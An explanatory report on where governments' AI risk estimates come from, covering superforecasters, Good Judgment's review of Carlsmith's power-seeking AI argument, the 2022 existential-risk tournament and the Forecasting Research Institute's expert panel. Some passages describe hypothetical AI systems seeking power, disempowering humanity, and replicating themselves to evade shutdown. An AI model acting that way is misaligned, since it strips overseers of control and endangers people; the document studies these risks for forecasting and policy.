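# Paid Forecasters, Expert Panels and Prediction Platforms as Sources of AI Risk Estimates for Governments

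## What are these estimates, and who produces them?

An AI risk estimate is a number for how likely artificial intelligence is to cause some serious harm, from a costly accident to human extinction. Governments cannot calculate it from past AI disasters because there have been hardly any, so they rely on estimates based on people's judgment. These come from forecasting firms, research institutes, consultancies, and websites where thousands of people post predictions or trade on them.

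Estimates of AI risk differ widely. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a Washington conference that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that runs and studies forecasting exercises, put a similar question to its standing panel of AI experts, who answered 2% by 2050 (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The following sections explain where such estimates come from, who pays for them, and how far an outsider can trust them.

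Some of the gap is real disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the same panel's forecasts mostly fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning about. But the two numbers also measure different things. The panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than one in ten of the world's people die within five years. Amodei gave no date and did not say what "really, really badly" covers. The interviewer had asked for his "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for the probability of doom, a term Amodei said he hated. Others gave his figure a more specific meaning. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took it to mean a society-ending disaster, and the Forecasting Research Institute, comparing it with its own panel's figure, called it a chance of human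 extinction within the next few decades. Axios defined p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but the words it quoted from Amodei don't mention that outcome.

Personal estimates of this kind span almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and around 20% from Elon Musk. It notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the number at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess."

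### What turns a number into a forecast

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied forecasting for decades, and much of his work starts from the observation that experts like to make predictions too vague to be held against them. He told a conference in June 2026 that a phrase such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% chance to an 80% chance (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Experts with a reputation have good reason to be vague, because giving a number can damage their standing if it turns out badly but won't improve it if it turns out well.

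In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics writer Harford (2026) says Tetlock's remedy was to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. The result is a probability forecast, meaning a stated chance that a defined event will happen by a given date. The panel's 2% fits this definition, but Amodei's 25% does not, and no later event could show it to have been too high or too low.

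A forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by any foreign national to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, and the question was about restricting an initial release. A reader who knew only the headline question would probably have counted it.

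How the event is defined also changes the estimate, often by more than forecasters disagree with one another. In that same survey, the institute asked about a "major harm event", meaning an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, compared with the panel's 2% for a "catastrophe" by the same year. With a gap that large, readers need to know the threshold to interpret either figure.

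### Keeping score

Once the event and the deadline are fixed, anyone can check a forecast, but a single result is very weak evidence of whether the stated chance was right. An event given a 10% chance can happen even if the 10% was correct. If a forecaster's 10% estimates are accurate, about one in ten of those events should happen. Forecasters call this match between stated chances and actual frequencies calibration, and measuring it takes many resolved questions.

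Calibration alone is cheap. Suppose it rains on 30% of the days in some town. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anybody deciding about an umbrella. Tetlock therefore names a second property, resolution, which is the ability to give high chances to the things that will happen and low ones to the things that won't. (The word has nothing to do with resolution criteria here, an unlucky overlap.)

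The Brier score reflects both. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 0.9 for an event that happened scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If the event had not happened, the score would have been 0.81. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

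Under this formula, forecasters do best by reporting what they really think. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, they should expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a rule that rewards honest reporting in this way a proper scoring rule.

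Under squared-error scoring, a forecaster can greatly overstate the chance of a very unlikely event and lose almost nothing. If the true chance of a disaster is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% has overstated it tenfold, but should expect a score only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, worse than one who says 0.1%. Someone who says 60% about a fair coin loses 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. For a government deciding what to spend on prevention, the tenfold error is likely to cost more. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) lists this among the problems that a tournament on human extinction would have to solve. The tournament's scoring rules would have to reward fine distinctions between very small probabilities, and its forecasters would need practice with probabilities below 1%, which few people get.

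### How forecasting became a business

Tetlock's first results, reported in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, showed that experts on politics and economics did little better than chance on average. US intelligence agencies wanted to know whether some method or group of people could do better, so in 2011 their research funding arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), opened a forecasting tournament. Over four years, thousands of ordinary people answered about 500 questions, such as whether Robert Mugabe would cease to be president of Zimbabwe by September 30, 2011, according to Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021). Five teams took part, and IARPA dropped any team that missed its accuracy benchmarks. After two years, the only team left was Good Judgment, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, a colleague at Pennsylvania.

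The team had found that a small group of its volunteers were exceptionally accurate, and it called them superforecasters. Most were generalists. Tetlock attributes their success less to inside knowledge than to their habits of thinking in probabilities, revising them when news comes in, and committing to a number.

What they were accurate about matters a good deal for AI. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the questions as generally looking more than a month but less than a year ahead, on matters where a reasonable answer would lie somewhere between 10% and 90%. A 2% chance of catastrophe by 2050 falls outside both limits, so the tournament is at best indirect evidence that superforecasters can get such a number right. (Anyone who looks up the old scores should also know that the tournament used the original form of the Brier score,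 which adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together and so comes out twice as large. On that scale the 0.9 forecast above scores 0.02 and the shrug 0.5.)

The winning team then became a company, Good Judgment Inc., which holds the trademark on "Superforecaster", though researchers also use the word for people with similar records and no tie to the firm. Good Judgment advertises a network of nearly 200 professionals. A client brings a topic, and the firm's staff help turn it into questions that can be resolved. The superforecasters discuss these on a private platform and post their probabilities within days, and an undisclosed algorithm combines them into one figure, updated daily. The firm also runs a free public site, Good Judgment Open, which has more than 100,000 users, and recruits from the best of them.

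### Why AI creates a demand for judgment

Weather services and home insurers have long records of past cases, so they have less need to pay people for their opinion of the odds. Nobody has such records for AI. No AI catastrophe of the size in the panel's question has ever happened, and the systems that might cause one are either a few months old or do not exist yet, so even a good record of what earlier systems did might be a poor guide.

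Governments cannot easily wait for data either. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed methods for predicting when AI will match humans at most economically valuable work. They found that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration, and warned that governments may have to make consequential decisions before the uncertainty clears up. The AI researcher Irving (2026) makes the same complaint in the title of *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, and personally puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Waiting is no help at all in testing a prediction of extinction, and Harford remarks drily that "set a deadline and wait" is "not wholly satisfactory" as a way of doing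 so.

Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Questions that resolve soon are easy to score but may have little to do with the long-run danger, while the questions policymakers care about most may take decades to resolve. They take seriously the objection that accuracy falls quickly toward chance as the horizon lengthens. They reply that short-range forecasts of warning signs could still guide small, timely policy changes, and that even moderately short-sighted forecasters would be useful for this.

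Sarma and colleagues point out that even an accurate estimate that an event has a 20% chance gives an official little information about whether any particular action would change it. One way around this is a conditional forecast, which estimates the chance of one event assuming another has happened. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. A government can use these estimates by watching for those abilities.

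### Who supplies the numbers

Six kinds of organization produce AI risk estimates or the raw material for them.

| Kind of supplier | Example | Who pays | What the client gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting firms | Good Judgment Inc. | Client organizations | Help with wording questions, probabilities that the firm updates daily, summary reports, training workshops |
| Non-profit research institutes | Forecasting Research Institute | Mainly philanthropic donors | Surveys of experts and superforecasters, studies of single risks, mostly open to the public |
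| Consultancies and contract researchers | Gladstone AI, RAND | Government agencies and other clients; donors too in RAND's case | A written analysis with scenarios and advice, sometimes without any probability of its own |
| Risk modellers | Moody's RMS | Insurers and reinsurers | A computer model that estimates losses across many simulated disasters |
| Forecasting platforms | Metaculus | Organizations that sponsor tournaments or hire forecasters | A crowd's forecasts on the client's questions, a private copy of the site, or professional forecasters |
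| Prediction markets | Kalshi, Polymarket | Traders, through their stakes and fees | There is usually no client; anyone can read the price as a probability |

Gladstone AI is a small American company that wrote a report on AI and national security under a contract with the US State Department and released it in 2024. RAND is a non-profit rather than a consultancy, but it also does research for clients. Its forecasting review deliberately endorses no forecast. Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND's researchers directed and checked their work. Moody's RMS built its business on modelling hurricanes and earthquakes, for which there are loss records. AI has no comparable records, so a modeller who wants to do the same for AI has to use expert judgment instead, and therefore needs forecasters too.

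Forecasting platforms and prediction markets both collect forecasts from a crowd, but only market participants stake money on being right. Metaculus, a public benefit corporation, collects and scores forecasts without trading. It also publishes reports on the results, such as *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), which covers a tournament between AI systems and Metaculus's professional forecasters. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that prediction markets went within a year "from an obscure hobby to a multi-billion dollar industry", though very little of that money is bet on AI catastrophe.

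The suppliers in the table are less separate than they look. Tetlock co-founded both Good Judgment and the Forecasting Research Institute, and the institute asks superforecasters and AI experts the same questions in its surveys. When a firm and an institute produce similar estimates, it may be worth checking how many of the same people contributed to both.

Many of these estimates are not commercial in the ordinary sense. Members of Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give money away, funded the work of Karger and colleagues. RAND paid for its review out of operating income and gifts. Universities also produce estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 participants. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. Forecasting is "commercialized"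 here only in the sense that a client, donor or sponsor pays for the judgment. Governments can read most of the published numbers for free. A client that commissions a forecast from a firm, institute or panel is mainly paying to choose the question.

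## How do paid superforecasters and tournaments arrive at an AI risk figure?

Open Philanthropy, an American philanthropic funder, paid Good Judgment Inc. $231,000 for superforecasters to review a report on AI risk by one of its own analysts, Joe Carlsmith. The project began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after the exchange collapsed. The contract required the superforecasters to put their own probabilities on each step of Carlsmith's argument. It also required them to forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most mental work) would arrive, and how likely it was to wipe out humanity or permanently curtail humanity's future. Open Philanthropy published a page about the contract, which it does not usually do, and the superforecasters' individual answers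 are also public, so anyone can trace how the project reached its final number.

### The argument under review

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. He worries that people will deploy such systems, that the systems will seek power in ways nobody intended, and that humans will permanently lose control. He counts this as an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. People might well survive it, so his figure is not an estimate of extinction risk.

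Carlsmith split the scenario into six premises covering the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The table shows his estimates beside the superforecasters' medians.

| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
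| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
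| **Overall probability** | **5%** | **0.3%** | **1%** |

Each premise's probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the chance that all six are true is the product of the probabilities: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note putting his overall estimate above 10%, but he did not change the six premises.

He also warned that he had not worded the premises precisely enough to "forecast" in the sense that prediction markets require. The premises have no resolution criteria, so two superforecasters could expect the same future and still give different numbers for the third premise because they disagree about what "much harder" means.

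### From 21 reviews to one number

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters worked through the premises individually. Good Judgment listed ten of them as AI experts. The firm then put the questions on its platform for discussion, let other superforecasters add forecasts, and reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023. The final figure of 1% is the median of everyone's last forecast.

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, that such systems would be feasible, in demand, and harder to make safe than unsafe. Their May estimates for these premises multiply to 42%, and his to 21%. They were much less worried about the last three, where their estimates multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. They doubted that AI would do a trillion dollars of damage even if unsafe systems were available, and they were almost sure that humanity would keep control even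 if that damage occurred.

Part of that gap has little to do with forecasting. The sixth premise is that a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe, and Carlsmith regarded this as mostly a question of ethics. No event could settle it, and a good record of forecasting elections and wars doesn't especially qualify someone to answer it. If the superforecasters had given this premise 95%, as he did, the product of their May medians would have more than doubled.

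That product is 0.2%, but the reported figure is 1%. In September, the medians multiplied to 0.9%, but the median overall answer was 0.3%. The product of the medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' own results, so neither mismatch is an arithmetic mistake. Suppose three forecasters judge a two-step argument. Ann gives the steps 20% and 90%, Bob gives 90% and 20%, and Carol gives 20% and 20%, so their own results are 18%, 18% and 4%. The median for each step is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%, but the median result is 18%. If Carol instead gives both steps 90%, the medians multiply to 81%, but the median result is still 18%.

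Multiplying the median answers to each question gives a forecast that nobody made, because each median can come from a different person. The median of the forecasters' overall answers is a better summary because it is at least close to what one of them believes. But a client who sees only the table of premises would calculate a fifth of the risk the panel reported.

The change from 0.3% to 1% is also hard to interpret because other superforecasters had joined by May 2023, so the increase reflects both changed minds and new people. The September answers ranged from 0.000002% to 15%. The forecaster who said 15% had given the premises probabilities that multiply to about 0.4%, and another who said 5% had given probabilities that multiply to less than 0.01%. These two may have counted routes to catastrophe that skip one of the premises, or they may not have multiplied their probabilities.

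On the supplementary questions, the superforecasters gave AGI a 12% chance of existing by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming it arrived by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that loss of control would cause extinction or a drastically curtailed future by 2200. They had earlier given an 80% chance that Carlsmith's powerful planning systems would be feasible by 2070. The 40% and 80% estimates are compatible because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith doubted that the difference justified so large a gap.

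He did not move his estimate far toward the panel's. He wrote that the reviews' arguments mostly had not persuaded him, and that he was unsure how much to defer to superforecasters' raw numbers on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He did become somewhat more skeptical of his own view, reasoning that because higher numbers from the panel would have made him more confident, lower ones should make him less confident.

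### Do long chains understate the risk?

Critics of arguments like Carlsmith's warn of a "multiple stage fallacy", a term associated with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. People hesitate to give any single step 95% or 99%, so each extra step lowers the overall estimate too much. Someone who never goes above 90% can put a six-step argument at 53% at most and a ten-step argument at 35%, however good the evidence. People also struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the next one. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, much of what now makes AI look manageable would have turned out to be wrong, so the next step should look more likely than it does today. Catastrophe might also arrive by a route that skips one of the steps.

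Carlsmith accepts the last point and calls his estimate a lower bound, though he adds that he would be a lot less worried if one of the premises proved false. He replies to the other points that shorter arguments have their own bias, because somebody who estimates the conclusion in one go can easily forget how many things have to happen first, and some outcomes do depend on many things. He also rewrote the argument with fewer premises, and again in terms of humanity being fine, and tried to make his probabilities agree across the versions. They could still all be too low, even if they agree.

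Another reviewer of the report thought that survival required a long list of things to go right, and put the risk above 77%. The two sides can use the same multiplication and get opposite answers, depending on whether they treat disaster or safety as the default. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters in its survey whether multiplying gave them a different answer from estimating directly, which is a sensible precaution for any commission of this type.

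### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and half were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Hadshar explains in an account written with the institute that participants deliberated in four stages. They refined their estimates and written reasons in teams, where experts and superforecasters read one another's work and argued about it. The institute offered prizes for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. On the long-run questions, it also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

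A catastrophe here meant much the same as in the institute's 2026 panel survey, a tenth or more of humanity dead within five years, and the tournament asked about extinction separately. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
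| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The AI rows give the AI experts' answers, and the any-cause rows give the answers of experts in all the fields. These figures are easy to mix up. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the institute's research director, Karger recalls the AI extinction figures as 6% and 1%, which are the any-cause figures.

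In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Superforecasters still thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100, but they thought nuclear war was more likely to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%). When the institute asked them to assume that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. So their optimism came partly from believing that such AI was a long way off.

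There are reasons to be careful with both groups' estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a leading concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts' 3% figure comes from those willing to spend months on existential risk. Karger says that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and a separate survey of the public found that answers depended heavily on how the Forecasting Research Institute presented the odds. The institute's later *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* did not favor either group, finding them about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

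### Why months of debate did not close the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, though they could earn money by persuading others. Some of them blamed the format. They had argued in comment threads with a dozen or so mostly anonymous usernames, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the original reasoning had faded from memory. The discussion also covered 59 questions, which left little time for the few that mattered most to the dispute about AI.

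*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a less forgiving explanation for why participants failed to converge. Ideal reasoners should have moved closer together after pooling their evidence for four months, but real people may look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will arrive in time to prove them wrong. The paper reports that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where they could expect correction. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

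*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, tested whether the two sides disagreed because they had never understood each other. It describes an adversarial collaboration, funded by Open Philanthropy, in which opponents worked together to find out what evidence would change their minds. In April and May 2023, 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants spent eight weeks on the question of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. This definition is much narrower than Carlsmith's.

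Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. All had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament, and the organizers picked people who had explained their reasoning well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, recruited starting with recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff. The institute paid everyone by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. Each participant had a video call with an opponent every two weeks and had to summarize the opponent's view. The skeptics also read a series of essays making the case for concern, and most of them attended sessions with experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

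The median skeptic began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%, but much of that drop had little to do with the debate. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of those six attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to new AI systems that spring. Since the organizers chose participants for their disagreement, neither 0.12% nor 20% is an estimate of what superforecasters or experts in general believe.

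Each side could summarize most of the other's arguments, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. But when the skeptics summarized the concerned group's case, they left out its first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics' own first argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. This is the same disagreement as the one over Carlsmith's chain.

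### Looking for a question that would settle it

The organizers and participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would shift people's views of the risk in 2100. They came up with about 250 ideas. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four that were worded more carefully.

To measure a crux, the researchers asked each person how likely the event was and what their risk estimate would be if it happened. Those answers and the person's current estimate determine what the estimate would be if the event did not happen, because the current estimate must equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate to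 28% if it did. If it did not, her estimate would have to fall to 15.7%, since 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 ≈ 20. A good crux is fairly likely to happen and would change her estimate a lot.

One of the best questions was close to Alice's. It asked whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could replicate on its own, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance, and would have raised their estimate of AI risk from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave the finding a 25% chance. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, a reduction of about 5%.

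To be consistent, a skeptic who is nearly certain must expect to stay nearly certain. Someone at 0.1%, for example, cannot expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever rising above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

Two popular indicators had no value as cruxes for the median person in either group: whether AI would speed up American economic growth by 2030, and whether the government would require testing of AI models before deployment. One of the strongest cruxes for each side was whether its own trusted peers would change their minds. If respected researchers on AI alignment (making AI do what people intend) revised their views, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%. Otherwise it would stay at about 32%. The equivalent crux for skeptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think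 this is mostly because participants trust their peers to have noticed something important, though they could not rule out conformity.

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans on more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI will lead to at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. But when the researchers asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the skeptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. Karger concludes that the groups differ largely over timing, and over whether the world usually changes slowly. He sees no evidence that a thousand hours of discussion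 would have settled their disagreement when 50 to 100 hours did not.

That may be premature, because the study was small and the researchers acknowledge that better cruxes may exist. The Forecasting Research Institute also noticed that skeptics spent longer on each question and were better at meeting deadlines, and wondered whether personality affects these forecasts. The disagreement about timing may matter less to governments than it seems. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

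### Forecasts that come with policy options

Conditional forecasts such as these do not show what a policy would achieve. Most participants considered everything the event would reveal about the world when they answered. If they expected more danger in a world with strict AI laws, that could be because governments pass such laws only when AI has become frightening.

The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting tries to link forecasts more closely to decisions. Unlike Good Judgment's review, its product is short advice to a political leader that starts from a professional team's forecast. The Centre describes policy as two predictions, one of what the future is likely to be and one, a conditional forecast, of how an intervention would change it. It complains that policy reports rarely make either explicit.

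The Swift Centre tried the idea out in a public competition in early 2026. Its forecasters supplied probabilities and detailed reasons on five topics: autonomous AI agents, jobs in British finance and IT, a possible AI investment bubble, G20 decisions on autonomous weapons, and biological threats that language models make easier. It limited the forecasts to events in the next 18 to 24 months, so that a minister could still act on them and anyone could soon check the forecasts. Entrants picked a forecast, said where they disagreed with it, and wrote a brief for a Secretary of State with a recommendation and up to three options, one of which could be to do nothing.

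The competition drew 29 briefs, which the Centre published with the forecasts on an open dashboard. Entrants were asked for each option's risks, costs and means of implementation, but not for how much it would change the forecast probability, so that second prediction remained harder to get in writing. The Centre chose the questions and volunteers wrote the advice, so the competition demonstrated the method more than a market for it. The Centre planned to take the best briefs directly to decision-makers because it expected officials with 15 minutes to read to use finished advice more readily than a long report.

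## How does a standing panel of AI experts produce a number?

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has answered five or six questions roughly once a month since June 2025, in rounds called waves. The estimate of a 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 comes from the ninth wave. The forecasters in the earlier Good Judgment review and 2022 tournament, by contrast, disbanded after giving their final answers.

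### Who sits on the panel

Murphy and colleagues wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they drew up lists in four fields. The computer scientists had written heavily cited or top-rated papers on AI. The economists were leading figures in their discipline or had published on AI and technology. The industry staff had worked on the most advanced models or at heavily funded AI companies, and the policy researchers came from institutions prominent in the debate. Invitees could also recommend colleagues. When the institute published its first results in November 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey. The largest group was the 119 who worked in policy.

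The lists held about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people (7%) took part. The institute also invited 67 superforecasters through Good Judgment, and 60 took part. Experts who accept such an invitation may think differently from those who ignore it. The volunteers had roughly as much experience as the invitees, but more of them had ties to effective altruism (28% against 14%) and fewer worked at a leading AI company (8% against 18%).

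The researchers correct for this with raking, a standard polling technique that gives some answers more weight so that the make-up of the group matches the original list. Raking brought the two shares to 12% and 16% and barely changed the results. That is reassuring about the first three waves, which mostly covered what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it. Ties to effective altruism probably matter more for the later questions about catastrophe. Weighting also cannot recover what the other 93% would have said.

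### From a questionnaire to a median

For each question, a panelist reads the resolution criteria and some background data, enters a forecast, and explains it in writing. If the question is whether something will happen, the forecast is a probability. If it is about a quantity, such as the share of work hours that AI will assist, the panelist gives low, middle and high estimates, and thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below the low one and a 25% chance of exceeding the high one.

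An expert earns about $167 per survey ($2,000 for a full year), a superforecaster $83 and a member of the public $8. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90. The institute also awards prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations. It keeps its criteria for judging explanations secret so that participants can't tailor their explanations to them.

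When no outside measure could settle a question, the institute asks panelists to predict what the panel itself will say later, such as whether most members will agree that AGI exists. These forecasts are easy to misread. The institute had to reword its first report, which had presented predicted shares of the panel's votes as the chances of different AI futures.

The institute reports results separately for the experts, the superforecasters and the public. The headline figure for each group is normally the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The public group started with about 1,400 people, most of whom had taken part in the institute's earlier studies, and is weighted to resemble the American population.

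### The risk figures of 2026

Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, included the catastrophe question, about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel answered it once with no assumption about AI progress, and again for worlds in which progress by 2030 is slow or rapid. These are the median experts' answers:

| Assumption about AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
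|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the rapid scenario as roughly five times as dangerous. That fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than twelve. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress adds risk because it leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would provoke a protective response before any event killed a tenth of humanity.

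How much weight the slow row deserves depends on how much of the slow scenario has already happened. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios of the same kind. In its slow scenario, AI by 2030 can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. By the end of 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. At least part of the slow scenario therefore seems to have arrived years early, though this doesn't apply to the robots.

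The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute divided each respondent's AI estimate by their estimate for all causes. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI if progress was rapid and about 30% if it was slow. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in everything else that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. The rest thought the non-AI risks were also substantial.

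Experts and superforecasters were less optimistic about smaller disasters. Experts gave a 62% chance of a "major harm event" (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) by 2050, compared with 70% from superforecasters and 35% from the public. Superforecasters usually give lower estimates than experts, and in the 2022 tournament their estimate of extinction from AI was about an eighth of the experts'. They may have gone higher here because 50 deaths is a low threshold by the standards of industrial accidents, and people who reason from past frequencies can easily imagine AI crossing it within 24 years. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event occurred by 2050, there was a 50% chance it would happen by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. For the median expert, this implies very roughly a 31% chance by 2035. Most expected the cause to be errors in critical infrastructure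 or a cyberattack, with military systems next.

The wave also covered political and financial harm. The median expert saw about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would turn authoritarian by 2040 if progress was rapid. The panel forecast that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2031 with rapid progress, or $46 billion with slow progress.

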